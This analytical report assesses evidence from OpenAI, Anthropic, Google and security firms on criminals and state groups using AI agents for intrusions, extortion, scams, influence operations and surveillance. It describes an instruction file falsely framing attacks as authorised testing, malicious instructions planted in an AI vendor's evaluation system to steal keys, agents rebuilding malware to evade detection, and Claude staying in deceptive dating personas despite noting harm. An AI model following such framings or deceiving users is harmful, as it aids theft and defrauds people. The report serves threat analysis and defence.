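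It is less clear whether the malware achieved the group's aims. Proofpoint described the operators exploring targets' systems and installing a remote management program when a target seemed interesting. But Mark Kelly, a Proofpoint researcher, told The Hacker News (2025) that the campaigns against Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which also involved other groups, had targeted about 15 to 20 organisations, and Proofpoint was not aware that any had been compromised. The two accounts would be consistent if the operators had been exploring computers that researchers had infected on purpose, but Proofpoint did not say so.

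#### What Volexity saw

Volexity detected the group's emails between June and August 2025. The senders claimed to be senior researchers at institutions that did not exist. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns*, some messages mixed English, Mandarin and German. The archives that carried the malware also held pornographic videos, meaningless text and Buddhist chants. Volexity found that no single trace proved the group had used a language model, but that the traces together strongly supported that conclusion.

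Volexity was more guarded about automation. The Hacker News' *From HealthKick to GOVERSHELL* (2025) quotes its assessment, made "with medium confidence", that the group had used automation, "LLM or otherwise", to generate and send its material, in some cases with little or no human oversight. Volexity therefore thought automation likely but did not conclude that a language model ran it.

A careless person could have made some of the same mistakes by pasting chatbot output in a language they couldn't read. Volexity counted up to 26 phishing emails in three days, which one person can send by hand. The incoherence is better evidence of automation than the volume, because someone who glanced at a message in three languages would probably have noticed.

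The choice of addresses also suggests automation. *Attacking Asia with AI*, an analysis by the Taiwanese security company CyCraft, says that the group collected addresses of former employees and template addresses that had never worked. These look like the output of either the target list generator that the ChatGPT users had researched or an ordinary scraper, a kind of program that copied addresses from websites long before language models existed. CyCraft named both possibilities.

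Elsewhere CyCraft was firmer than Volexity. It called the use of language models to automate phishing emails and malware components a defining characteristic of the group, and took the errors as a sign that the text had been generated "without human oversight". CyCraft left out Volexity's medium confidence rating and its restriction to some cases.

#### Where each part stands

OpenAI saw users researching a phishing system, and Volexity saw emails that such a system might have sent, but nobody has published evidence of the system itself. OpenAI did not date the DeepSeek research, so the users may have begun it after sending the emails that Volexity found.

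| Part of the activity | Level reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails written with ChatGPT | Produced, and probably used | OpenAI had the text, and one account's email address had reportedly sent phishing messages |
| HealthKick and GOVERSHELL malware | Used in a campaign | Proofpoint and Volexity found it in phishing campaigns |
| ChatGPT's contribution to that malware | Produced, and perhaps assembled | OpenAI found overlapping details in the code |
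| Scripts built around scanning programs | Produced | OpenAI saw the requests and answers, with no outside sign of use |
| Automated writing and sending of emails, by any method | Used in a campaign, with medium confidence | Volexity's reading of the incoherent emails |
| Mass phishing system using DeepSeek | Asked for | OpenAI saw exploratory research |

None of these parts is confirmed at level 5. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Volexity said it lacked the data to judge whether the group's use of language models had succeeded, but expected so many tailored emails to create a significant number of chances to break in.

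The DeepSeek system could have reached any level without OpenAI noticing. If the group used DeepSeek's online service, DeepSeek may have records of it. If the group downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers, only the group would have complete records.

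## Intrusion campaigns in which automation was reported running

Since August 2025, Anthropic has published several hacking cases based on records of AI agents at work. Google has learned of others by investigating break-ins and finding servers that attackers left exposed. The numbers in these cases can be hard to interpret, because an organisation described as "targeted" may have lost its data or may only have been a name on a list.

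### Stealing data for ransom

The criminal in Anthropic's August 2025 case, labelled GTG-2002, copied organisations' data and threatened to publish it. Anthropic said the affected organisations were in government, healthcare and the emergency services, or were religious institutions.

The criminal gave Claude Code a standing instruction file that listed preferred methods and falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Anthropic wrote that the file was only a guide and that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to copy. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. It wrote a separate ransom note for each victim, with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, and the notes appeared on the victims' machines. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic wrote in its summary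 that some exceeded $500,000.

It is harder to tell how much the criminal still did. Anthropic describes Claude in some passages as acting on the victims' networks and in others as "providing guidance" during live break-ins. The second description suggests that a person was following along and perhaps typing commands.

On Anthropic's evidence, the theft reaches level 5, shown to have worked. The company reports that Claude extracted Social Security numbers, bank details and patient records from organisations that included a defence contractor and a financial institution. The extortion reaches only level 4, because Anthropic reports demands but no payments. The figure of at least 17 organisations counts potential victims. Anthropic's report also includes sample ransom notes and a list of objectives achieved in one hack, but it labels all of these as simulated, so they can't serve as evidence.

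In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described agents doing most of the hands-on work for a suspected state-sponsored group. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom it tracks together as GTG-50014, most resembled the criminal of 2025. They had separate tools, but they all used stolen logins to take companies' customer data and then demanded money for it.

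Some of their automation was ordinary software. One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented cloud computers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them, with a ready-made scanning program, for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The logins for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with that affiliate came from this search and from access tokens stolen from users of the code-hosting site GitHub.

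Agents did more once an affiliate was inside a victim's systems. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, the affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies. Anyone who holds these tokens can get into an account without a password. Anthropic wrote that AI agents "performed nearly all of the work". It did not say how many of the more than 40 companies the affiliate later entered.

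An attack on a different software company reached the data of thousands of customer organisations. Anthropic says Claude sped up the research for that attack and helped build tools for bulk copying, so a person may have steered it more closely. The affiliates generally gave Claude a broad goal, such as using a stolen login, and let it work out the rest. Many apparently did not understand the systems they were stealing data from.

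The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but Anthropic does not report that they copied them. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the current in car chargers installed in customers' homes, which Anthropic reports only as their claim. As in the 2025 case, Anthropic does not mention anyone paying a ransom.

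### Stolen keys and an unreleased model

The affiliates also stole their victims' API keys and ran further attacks with them. One affiliate used a single stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and probed an identity service.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, made AI companies the main target. In one of the earlier attacks, the actor stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it from the victim or from buyers. The actor then planted malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations, and obtained the keys stored there, which gave access to several providers' models. The actor's software switched to those keys automatically, so the vendor paid for attacks on itself and others.

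A second wave from the same infrastructure targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. The actor had found one approach that worked and repeated it with small changes.

GTG-50020 used at least two automated workflows for intrusions. In the first, the actor wrote a file for each target specifying what to attack, and agents then worked in parallel and checked one another's findings. The second ran on an attack platform that anyone can download, with agents that looked for weaknesses in live web applications and exploited them without supervision. A human therefore chose the targets in both workflows, but did little else in the second until results arrived.

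The actor wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen different attempts failed, and Anthropic says that the actor never got into Anthropic's systems. Anthropic was well placed to check this because the target was its own model, but it also has an interest in reporting that nobody got in. Anthropic confirms that one other AI vendor's keys were stolen. It says that the actor attacked about thirty more companies but doesn't say how many of those attacks succeeded. The campaign against the thirty is therefore confirmed as used (level 4), while the theft from the first vendor is confirmed as having worked.

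### One hacktivist with several agents

Anthropic places the campaign of the French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, among the most autonomous in its report. In one attack, the hacktivist found that a platform for managing political campaigns had left a search function open. The agents queried it repeatedly until they had about 140,000 records, some of which gave people's political opinions. In another, the hacktivist and Claude developed an exploit for a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four victims' sites.

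Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist copied between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist prepared an archive for each victim on a leak site and put the search platform for personal data online.

The theft and the publication both reach level 5. Anthropic doesn't report how many people used the search platform or what happened to anyone listed in it. The hacktivist still picked the political targets and gave the agents their tasks.

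### Espionage

The largest spying case Anthropic describes involves GTG-20006, whose activity Anthropic found consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. One operator, a Russian speaker, used the name "JackPoterz". GTG-20006 targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, their military intelligence, and companies that make drones or drone parts.

AI ran large parts of the phishing operation, including setting up the websites behind the emails, sending the emails and watching for victims. It also sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and rebuilt it if they had.

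Anthropic describes how well the rebuilding worked more cautiously than its summary might suggest. It wrote that the agents "were designed to" keep rebuilding the malware until no product recognised it, and that capable attackers can now outrun new detection rules "at least in theory". It confirms that the group used the system but gives no figures for how often, or for how long, a rebuilt program stayed hidden.

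The human operators mainly adjusted the instruction files that drove these workflows. They also chose each target, according to Anthropic's comparison of its cases, and directed the agents inside victims' networks. A few jobs ran on a schedule with nobody involved, including one that kept copying files from victims' cloud storage.

Much of this activity succeeded. The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes from at least two drone-component makers and stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. It broke into at least three companies that manage guest Wi-Fi for hotels, apparently to reach travellers connected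 with Ukraine.

GTG-10007, the Changsha group that included two undergraduates, ran several projects at once. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. A lead agent often divided the work among many other agents, and the group saved target lists and stolen passwords between sessions so the agents could resume where they had stopped.

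The group's most productive project was a search for zero-days, weaknesses that the maker of a product doesn't yet know about. One workflow produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. The group also found several previously unknown weaknesses in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. It developed working attack programs for several families of network equipment and tried to exploit equipment of the same kind at a number of government organisations. Anthropic does not report that these attempts succeeded.

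In the most autonomous part of the operation, which involved no break-ins, thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule without human involvement. The material included American military contract postings, and a connected pipeline summarized it in the style of intelligence reports. The operators did take part in the intrusions, working with the agents.

Anthropic reports three successful intrusions. The group extracted hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Anthropic also writes that the group limited its hands-on work to victims in China. The intrusion at the government agency is inconsistent with this unless an automated workflow retrieved the records, and Anthropic does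 not explain the inconsistency.

### How many targets became victims

| Anthropic case | Organisations targeted | Break-ins | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion | No separate count | At least 17 "potentially" affected | Theft worked; no ransom payment reported |
| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates | No total | No total; several large breaches described | Theft worked; no ransom payment reported |
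| GTG-50020, attacks on AI companies | About 30 in the second wave | One AI vendor and at least one earlier victim | Theft of keys worked; access to the unreleased model failed |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 | Theft and publication worked |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 | About a dozen described | Theft worked |
| GTG-10007, group in Changsha | About 50 | Three described | Some theft worked; attacks on network equipment only attempted |

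Anthropic gives no total for GTG-20006's break-ins, so the figure of a dozen comes from adding up the victims it describes, some of which may overlap. Anthropic's figure of more than 20 covers organisations that appeared in the group's "operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations", so the group may only have studied some of them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, which implies that all of them were victims.

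Anthropic's totals don't separate the organisations that an actor attacked from those it only looked at, which affects any success rate calculated from them. The hacktivist got into a third of the 42 targets, and the Changsha group got into about 6% of its 50, if the three break-ins described were its only ones. But the Changsha group added to its target list through automated internet searches, which can add names with almost no effort. If it seriously attacked only ten of the 50, its success rate was about the same as the hacktivist's.

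One break-in can also produce many victims when the breached company holds its customers' data. The affiliate who took the data of 200 organisations needed to break into only one. Counting all 200 as victims would reflect the scale of the theft better than counting break-ins, but it would overstate how many systems the agents had defeated.

### Agent frameworks in Google's reports

Google can also use Mandiant to investigate attacks that did not involve Gemini. On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published an update covering the second quarter of the year. The update's main example of automation was the six-hour theft of login details.

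According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Mandiant traced a credential-theft campaign to an actor who was probably after money. The actor broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a framework of AI agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected logins. They fixed errors and changed the internet addresses they worked from without a human operator.

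According to ITPro's opening line, AI agents also broke into the cloud systems, but its fuller description, like SiliconANGLE's, attributes that step to the actor. The actor had also prepared the instruction files in advance. The agents compromised thousands of third-party logins, so the collection itself reaches level 5. The published accounts do not report what the actor did with the logins.

CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that Google's researchers came across a second system, a platform called "Recon", on an attacker's exposed control server. The platform had instruction and memory files for agents, and it later appeared as a finished dashboard for sorting and checking more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. Google could observe the software and the stolen passwords and keys, but the total doesn't show how many of them Recon's agents had gathered themselves.

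Other projects in the September update did not get as far as the six-hour theft. One espionage group linked to China used Gemini to design an agent that would study a target's network and decide what to do next. The group did not get past trying to build the framework, and Google disabled its accounts and other assets. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a separate China-linked group experimenting with an automated pipeline for breaking in and for the work that follows. That group asked several models to write attack scripts and phishing emails and to fix errors. Both projects stand at the lower levels, asked for or partly produced.

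Google also suspected that UNC6508, another China-linked group, was running freely downloadable models inside cloud systems it had broken into. Commercial AI providers would have no record of the prompts sent to those models.

CyberInsider reports that in September Google had still not observed anyone running a fully autonomous pipeline that discovered zero-days and exploited them against real targets. SiliconANGLE reports more broadly that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild. CyberInsider's narrower version is easier to reconcile with the six-hour theft, in which agents ran unattended but used familiar techniques.

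#### The November claim

The position changed within weeks. On 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised defenders on intrusions by threat actors using ARTEX and similar security-testing frameworks. The group's next quarterly update, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, followed on 16 November.

*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that researchers named "exploit_agent". It combined several agents and models to follow security fixes in widely used software. From each fix, the system worked out the weakness it addressed, wrote a program to exploit that weakness and ran the attack. Google said that threat actors had used such tools to automate the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses "without a human in the loop for the first time".

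The evidence for this came largely from a staging server, a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data. Investigators found the attackers' code there with comments in Russian, along with scripts for exploring a victim's network and guessing passwords, and victim data that pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google concluded that the attackers spoke Russian but did not name a group or a government.

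The claim that nobody took part during the attacks is an inference from this evidence. The word "first" is also an inference, and Otto presents it as what Google's analysts believe. Code can show that a system was built to run unattended, and stolen data that somebody attacked real victims, but to connect the two, investigators would need records of exploit_agent breaking into those particular websites. A person could have used the other scripts on the server to do it. Google may well have such records, but Otto's account mentions none and gives no number of victims. The published evidence confirms that the framework was used in a campaign, where it probably worked.

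"Without a human" should also be read narrowly. One of the files on the server contained instructions for entering API keys, so the attackers evidently expected a person to set the system up. In *Google*, a news report for The Hill, Mancini (2026) quotes Google's statement that attacks now happen "all without human involvement", but also reports that Google rated the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. Both can be true if a person starts the system and collects the results while the system does everything in between. "First" can only mean the first by threat actors, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, during an evaluation.

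The system in the November case starts from a published fix, so it attacks a weakness the maker already knows about and works only on computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix. It is not discovering zero-days, so the case doesn't cross the exact line that Google drew in September, at least as CyberInsider reported it. Mancini quotes Google's John Hultquist as saying that the attacks do not rely on "groundbreaking methods" and go after "unfixed issues" faster and on a larger scale. For a website owner who takes a week to install updates, such attacks may be a more immediate danger than zero-days.

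Google also saw attackers use two ready-made frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, to target an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Otto describes these organisations as targets and reports no break-ins. A China-linked group was meanwhile building its own framework, probably for espionage.

Generating attack programs automatically is still much easier than generating ones that work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two weaknesses on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Google thought AI had probably written them, and most did not work. The same update counts 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The count includes zero-days found by any method, so it doesn't show how many an AI system discovered.

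## Fraud and influence campaigns in which automation was reported running

Fraud and influence campaigns depend on how people react, whereas a hacker's agent can usually detect within seconds, from the other computer's response, whether a command worked. A model can correctly do a campaign's repeated work of writing, translating, posting and tracking replies without anyone paying or even reading. The scripts behind the false résumés had the same limit, since an employer still had to believe each one.

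If a scammer's chatbot runs through an API, the provider may be able to read both sides of every conversation and count the messages without learning whether anyone paid.

### Staff and a chatbot in one romance scam

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an Indonesian romance scam that it called "Date Bait." It banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer.

The chatbot that played the "receptionist" handled only the first stage. On Telegram, staff did some of the work by typing into ChatGPT, and more software did the rest through the API. The "mentors" who pressed for money used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that a program decided how much to demand. The scam's dating platforms also displayed AI-generated announcements congratulating made-up customers on winning prizes.

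The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI wrote that its main evidence was the scammers' own inputs and that it could not verify these claims. But the case study opens by describing the scheme as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", which is a stronger claim, because a man who chats with a fake receptionist may not have paid anything. The daily "kill" values don't confirm that hundreds of victims paid, since they were only estimates.

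One letter told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, but at the early 2026 exchange rate of roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it was about $1,200.

The chatbot is confirmed as used in a campaign (level 4). The scam's income rests on the scammers' word.

### A network that worked mostly by hand

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes another network that very likely operated from Cambodia, probably around the border city of Poipet. OpenAI investigated after a lead from WhatsApp. The staff ran investment, romance and gambling scams and posed as police officers collecting fines. They used ChatGPT to translate and draft messages, invent personas, and make images of passports, legal notices and a cryptocurrency trading screen. The report mentions no chatbot, API customer or script.

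The network's own messages suggested that it, too, may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and that some victims had lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify the losses. The network wasn't obviously smaller than Date Bait on these figures, although "hundreds" may be the total for one operation and the number at any one time for the other.

A scam compound may keep working by hand because its labour is cheap, and an employer whose workers can't leave has less reason to pay for automation. Users in the Poipet network kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, but OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances.

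### Dating apps with thousands of AI personas

Anthropic's September 2026 report has better numbers for the fraud case because the operation used Claude to hold the conversations. GTG-15001, an app studio in China, ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans and advertised them as fully human. About three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people across roughly 2.36 million messages.

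If the personas sent all of those messages, they sent nearly 170,000 a day. A person sending one message a minute for ten hours would send 600, so the studio would have needed about 280 people typing every day to send that many.

Users had a limited number of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins. To make the apps seem genuine, the studio paid gig workers to do what Claude could not, mainly live video calls and following users back on social media. When one of these workers chatted with a user, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio's software also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

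Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the payments behind it. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning but continued the role-play, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

Anthropic's evidence that this system was used on real people is much stronger than the scammers' figures in Date Bait. But Anthropic reports no revenue, so its evidence about money is no better.

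### Nearly nine thousand articles with few readers

LKM, the French advertising agency with the false news sites, automated publishing on a similar scale. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-54002. The roughly 70 sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. Some articles were original, while others slanted one real story in opposite directions for different audiences.

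On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. The 318 articles Anthropic found about Congo typically supported its government. Anthropic suspected that a customer had a stake in the conflict, but could not confirm who had commissioned the articles and found no sign that a government was directing the work.

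LKM's pipeline worked as designed, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement from real readers. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, before it could build an audience. But LKM had registered the sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had several months to find readers. Lack of time probably wasn't the only reason it failed to find them.

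Whether LKM itself failed depends on its goals. A firm that sells influence can deliver the articles and collect its fee before the customer learns that nobody read them. LKM also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which may take longer than attracting readers on X.

### How the Breakout Scale rates reach

Anthropic placed LKM's network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. Nimmo (2020) proposed the scale's six categories in *The Breakout Scale* because investigators can seldom measure whether propaganda changed anyone's mind, and often don't know what its makers wanted. Investigators can observe whether a message "breaks out", Nimmo's term for spreading from where the operators planted it into new communities.

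| Category | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the first community | Batches of 50 tweets, many praising a Kenyan minister |
| Two | Spread to new communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread | LKM's news sites and X accounts |
| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", a Russian network on X and Telegram |
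| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | The Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic |
| Five | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim about Google, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The 2016 leak of Democratic Party emails, after which senior officials resigned |

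LKM reached Category Two by the second route because it published on both its own websites and X, but Anthropic found no evidence that the stories had spread beyond the network's own activity. The number of articles does not affect the rating. LKM would have been in Category One if it had used only X and had equally few readers.

Nimmo presents the scale as a measure of potential impact at a given moment. An operation can move up the scale and later fall back, and a politician may repeat a false story in a debate without persuading anyone.

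Reaching an existing audience helps an operation more than producing a lot of content does. In the case OpenAI calls "No Bell", a user probably in Russia wrote long articles with ChatGPT, and African news websites published many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. OpenAI found that byline on 53 articles and put the operation at the low end of Category Four. It scored higher than LKM because established news sites carried its work.

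In the "Fish Food" case, a user connected with the Russian media network Rybar had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The tweet on an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while one on an account with 827 followers received 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. LKM could generate articles in bulk, but its new sites had no large following.

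### Scripted news and manufactured views

One person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, whom Anthropic calls GTG-54006, ran a smaller automated newsroom alone. A script sent requests to Claude through the API for false news in fixed batches, each with 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image-generator prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which is about 100 batches. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and were meant for rural supporters with limited literacy.

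Anthropic found videos matching this output on several channels and rated the operation Category Three, but reported no evidence that the content had reached an audience outside those accounts. By Nimmo's definition, an operation on several platforms with no breakout belongs in Category Two, unless some of the channels belonged to unconnected people who had picked up the videos. Anthropic could not identify all the channels, so the higher rating may be right, but it doesn't establish that the videos found an audience.

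In another case, GTG-84005, Claude helped build a platform that targeted voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and managed about a thousand fake X accounts. An operator could set the number of artificial views a politician's account should receive, and one request was for a million. Anthropic linked the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to it.

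The platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official. Anthropic could not verify these figures, which came from the operators' own software. The fake accounts could supply all the views a customer ordered without any voter seeing the post. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two.

### Campaigns that don't need a large audience

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns that try to go viral but misses those that can succeed without wide exposure. It proposes also taking into account conversations between individuals and AI, and the slow work of joining a community.

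Anthropic linked the operation GTG-84006 to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise that an AI was involved. The operators also used nearly 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

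This operation scored two, the same as LKM's unread articles. The rating is correct under the scale's rules, but an Iranian who confides in someone posing as a friend may face more danger than a person who reads a fake news site.

A propaganda site with almost no visitors could still reach people if chatbots repeat its claims. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) commissioned tests of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, with questions on subjects chosen because mainstream news barely covers them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned websites in about seven in ten of the 128 answers counted for each. The tests concerned Russian-aligned sites and thinly covered subjects, so they don't show that chatbots repeated claims from LKM's articles.

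### "Cyber special operations"

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 this person had asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The plan included negative comments about her, complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on it.

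At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same operation. The report covered five of the plan's six themes and listed hashtags the operators said they had launched. OpenAI searched for one of the hashtags and found a small number of posts using it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, dating from late October onwards. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

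OpenAI had the plan, a report that somebody had carried it out, and public posts that matched both. This is good evidence that the campaign reached level 4 without ChatGPT. The operators evidently had other ways to do the work after ChatGPT refused.

The operation's posts had little visible effect. By 28 November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular Pixiv image had 108. OpenAI's sample was probably incomplete, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days.

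The status reports also described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. According to the reports, it had 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms. Staff reportedly used locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen to monitor and profile people, translate and write. OpenAI could not confirm these claims, and officials reporting to their superiors have reasons to exaggerate. The references to hundreds of staff suggest that people still did much of the work.

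According to the reports, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. This figure is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

Other parts of the programme did not depend on persuading readers. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints against the dissident Hui Bo and that X had restricted his account as a result. In late November 2025, OpenAI found that the account was restricted and that copies of it appeared in search results, but it could not confirm that complaints had caused the restriction. If they had, the operators had made a critic harder to find.

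### Automated surveillance

A surveillance system succeeds when it gives an official usable information about someone. The AI provider can often see that information because its model wrote the report.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Chinese municipal cyber police force that used Claude Code to collect online posts, query a government database and send daily reports to supervisors. In a linked case, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and turned its method into a manual for colleagues. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone acted on the answer.

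The contractor with Chinese government clients ran a similar pipeline, GTG-14022, which processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity and rewrote it in official terminology. Anthropic took the steady daily volume as a sign that this was routine office work.

In Iran, two security units that Anthropic tracks together as GTG-34007 used 16 Claude accounts. One unit built a browser extension disguised as a prayer-times tool, and a member of the unit then used it to collect social media users' identities in bulk. The extension reached level 5 because it collected what the unit wanted. The other unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Its organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year.

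Anthropic found that another system, GTG-54009, was still in a pilot stage. It is a commercial platform for sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning, and Anthropic linked it to the surveillance vendor S2T. Anthropic also found more than 255 invented social media personas that the operators did not seem to have used.

In Mali, the consultant's telephone surveillance system covers all three national mobile networks, which have roughly 25 million SIM cards. It can produce an intelligence dossier on any number without a court order. Anthropic confirms that the system is in place, but has no records of the dossiers and does not report whom the intelligence service has used the system against.

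## How much of a campaign was automated: percentages and the human part

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese espionage campaign. Politicians and journalists have repeated the figure, and security researchers have criticized it. The figure could apply to an attack in which a person approved every stage, or to one in which the person came back the next day to collect the results. Many campaigns mix several degrees of automation.

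### Degrees of automation

| Degree | What the person does | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with writing a tool | Puts the code together and runs it | Writes code, then has no further part | The Russian-speaking developer of the ScopeCreep malware |
| A script started by hand | Starts each run and uses the results | Nothing, or one fixed step within the script | The looping scripts that wrote false résumés |
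| An agent acting under direction | Sets goals, then approves or redirects the work | Chooses and runs commands between instructions | Agents inside victims' networks in the Russian espionage case |
| A system running unattended | Sets it up and collects the results | Makes the choices that arise, if the system uses a model at all | The thirteen agents with which the Changsha group collected public material |

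It is unclear whether a scheduled job counts as AI automation if it needs no model once it is written. Anthropic counts the Russian espionage group's scheduled jobs, which copied victims' files and renewed stolen access tokens, as work with no human involvement. Nobody directs or approves such jobs while they run, but administrators have scheduled backups in much the same way for decades, and the model may have contributed only the code. One way to distinguish such a job from an agent is whether it keeps running after the provider bans the account. A job made only of code does, while an agent stops until the actor finds it another model.

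An agent that waits for permission is also a borderline case if the operator always approves its requests, because an operator who approves them without reading them slows the attack down but doesn't direct it. To classify such a system, investigators would need to know how often the operator refused a request or changed the plan.

A higher degree of automation doesn't always save more labour. A ShinyHunters affiliate used an ordinary scanning program to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords. No person could have read through that many apps, yet the program made none of the choices that an agent makes.

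The degree of automation can also vary within a campaign. In the Indonesian romance scam, the chatbot that played the receptionist answered men by itself, while staff pressed them for money. Rating each part separately makes more sense than giving the whole campaign one label.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. It called the actor GTG-1002 and later wrote the name as GTG-10002. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities in AI models, told a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing on 17 December 2025 that Anthropic had found the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

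Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As evidence, Graham cited the network the group used to hide its connections, its choice of targets, and its operators' habits of keeping Chinese working hours, taking lunch breaks and observing national holidays.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but named no victims and gave no exact number. If a handful means five, the group broke into about one in six of its targets.

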